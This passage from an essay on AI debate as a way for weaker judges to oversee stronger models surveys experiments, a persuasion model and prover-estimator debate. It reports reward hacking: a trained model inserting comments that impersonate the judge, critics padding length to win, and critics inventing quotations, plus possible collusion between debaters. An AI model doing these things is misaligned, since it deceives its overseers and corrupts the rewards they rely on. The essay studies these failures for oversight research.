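An agent that concedes in this game loses, so it has no reason to agree just to be agreeable. Making a debater commit to one answer also makes lying harder. In the only experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge saw just six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

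Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents for being honest. They rejected this because training has no independent check for honesty, so the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

Fixed sides protect the debaters from pressure to agree, but the judge remains open to persuasion. A simple model shows what an opponent can and can't do about this. Let e be the strength of the evidence for the right answer, as the judge understands it, and let s_R and s_W be the persuasive skill of the agents arguing for the right and wrong answers. The judge's chance of choosing correctly is then:

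P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e + s_R − s_W)))

With e = 1 and no debaters, the judge is right 73% of the time. A single adviser with a skill of 2 raises this to 95% when arguing for the right answer but lowers it to 27% when arguing for the wrong one, for an average of 61%. Two equally skilled debaters cancel each other out, so the judge is again right 73% of the time. An opponent therefore protects the judge from a persuasive adviser, but debate beats a judge working alone only if the debaters also add evidence that the judge lacked or would have missed.

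The two skills may not cancel out, because a false answer can be easier to make convincing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. An opponent might have exposed some of the false claims, but the result is a reason for caution when the judge knows little about the question.

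### Early tests with AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo had the whole story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

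| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is encouraging, but the experiment's design favors debate because every genuine quotation gives the judge new evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

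*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested debate on nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. Each task had 128 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but its advantage over a judge working alone was much less consistent. When the judges could not see the source text, debate helped all but the weakest of them, though being able to read the text helped more. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone. One round of debate worked as well as three.

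Kenton and colleagues also had agents defend the answer they would have chosen anyway. With a single adviser, judges tended to accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the agent chose correctly 84% of the time. At that rate, overall accuracy improves only if the judge gains more than five points of accuracy on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones.

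### People and AI models as judges

People benefited from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn.

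Before the debate, 41.3% of the human judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. These percentages imply that the number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing would typically give about 46 correct answers, plus or minus five, so the final score is not clearly better than chance. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group finished 8.9 percentage points ahead of the single-adviser group, but the standard error of that gap is about 7.6 points.

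The results for AI judges depended on the model:

| AI judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models had already learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little. Gemma had also learned many of the answers but lost a third of its correct ones overall, so hearing both sides can make a weak judge less accurate.

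### A critic who knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic (another copy of the model) decided whether to agree with the solution. After both argued their positions, a weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was correct. This design is between cooperative and oversight debate, because the critic can agree but neither agent can change its position.

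They scored the judges on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, and compared debate with a single adviser defending its own solution.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
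| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In the three pairs that improved, the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge would work through it. With a critic, these judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

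In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking solutions itself. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20b had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written. The study had only five pairs, so it can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and the models' general ability.

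Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A solution, one critique and a verdict worked as well as the full debate and used less computation. This is consistent with cooperative debates, where most of the gain comes in the first exchange.

### What agents learn when winning is the goal

These experiments used models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate training made judges more accurate on questions about hidden texts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried it on maths problems with a stronger model and a weaker judge, both from the Gemini 2.5 family.

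Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. For instance, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key determined the rewards. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak. This matters when researchers have no answer key to help them decide when to stop training.

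The critics also learned bad habits. In early trials without a word limit, their critiques grew longer until they won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Even then, critics told to confirm correct solutions almost stopped doing so, because conceding meant losing. With a weaker judge, they invented quotations. Rewarding agents for winning removes the false consensus of cooperative debate, but it can produce critics who object to everything, including sound hypotheses.

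### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could catch a false count of primes because he could tell which half of the range was wrong. Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is false but can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two big primes. A quick test shows both agents that the claim is false. Alice then splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to pick a range that contains one, which is impractical if the number is large enough. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in debates between people.

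*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest agent can win with a practical amount of computation. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a person can check.

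Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither agent can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and argues that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to guess which claim was false, and he would lose nine times out of ten.

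The protocol also rejects some sound arguments, because Bob can cast doubt on many small claims at once. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, an argument with stability ρ satisfies:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

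Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 20%. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, and a 5% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion wrong up to 50% of the time.

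This theorem is about idealised debaters, and it assumes that human judgement can settle the smallest claims, which is often impossible for a new hypothesis. The July 2026 version repairs the proof by correcting an error in how the original defined stability.

### Debating the experiment instead of the hypothesis

Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed. Debates over untested hypotheses often have the same problem. If two agents argue over whether easy-to-hard training will raise a model's scores, and no existing data bear on the question, the judge can only reward the more convincing argument. Matches in the co-scientist's tournament have the same weakness when they depend on which hypothesis is true.

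The original proposal lets an agent win by showing that nobody can know the answer yet. That would often be the correct result for a new hypothesis, but it doesn't help a research team decide what to test.

Whether an experiment can distinguish between two explanations is a narrower question, and it may be answerable before anyone runs the experiment. For example, a gain from easy-to-hard training could come from the problems' difficulty or from their length. Comparing easy-to-hard order with random order can't separate these explanations, because both predict a gain. If all the problems are the same length, however, the difficulty explanation might predict a two-point gain and the length explanation no gain.

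If the researchers favour the difficulty explanation whenever the measured gain exceeds one point, their chance of choosing correctly between the two is:

Φ(1 / (σ√(2/n)))

σ is the standard deviation between identical training runs, n is the number of runs per condition, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. If σ is 1.5 points, the chance is 68% with one run per condition, 85% with five and 92% with nine. In the comparison with random order, the chance is 50% for any number of runs.

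The agents can now argue about something the judge can check. The critic might object that the easy "same length" problems average 40 words and the hard ones 60, so the length explanation would also predict a gain. The judge can settle this by counting the words. As in the passport example, the debate has turned a difficult question into one that is easy to check. Khan and colleagues likewise expect useful debates to rely on evidence the judge can verify, such as experimental data in physics.

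Assigning sides would be risky even here. If the experiment is sound, a critic that has to oppose it can only quibble or mislead. It seems better to let the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, and to choose a critic that is better than the judge at spotting flawed experiments. Each agent also needs to state in advance what its explanation predicts, for the same reason that the liar in the digit game had to name a digit. Otherwise, an agent could claim afterwards that its explanation had predicted whatever happened.

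The narrower question leaves a lot out. An experiment can separate two explanations even though a third is correct, or settle a question that isn't worth asking. The case for an experiment also fails if the predictions don't differ, the lengths don't match or there are too few runs. Any one of these is enough, so a judge can't treat a few minor doubts as harmless.

Elasky and colleagues name experimental design as a long-term aim, but they have tested debate only on tasks with checkable answers, in code, logic and maths. Published experiments could provide a test with known answers. Researchers could collect some whose designs later proved flawed and others that held up, and remove the results. They could then compare how well a weak judge identifies the flawed designs when working alone, with one critique, and with two agents arguing opposing sides. The debaters should not be able to recognise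 the papers, or they might recall the flaws instead of finding them.
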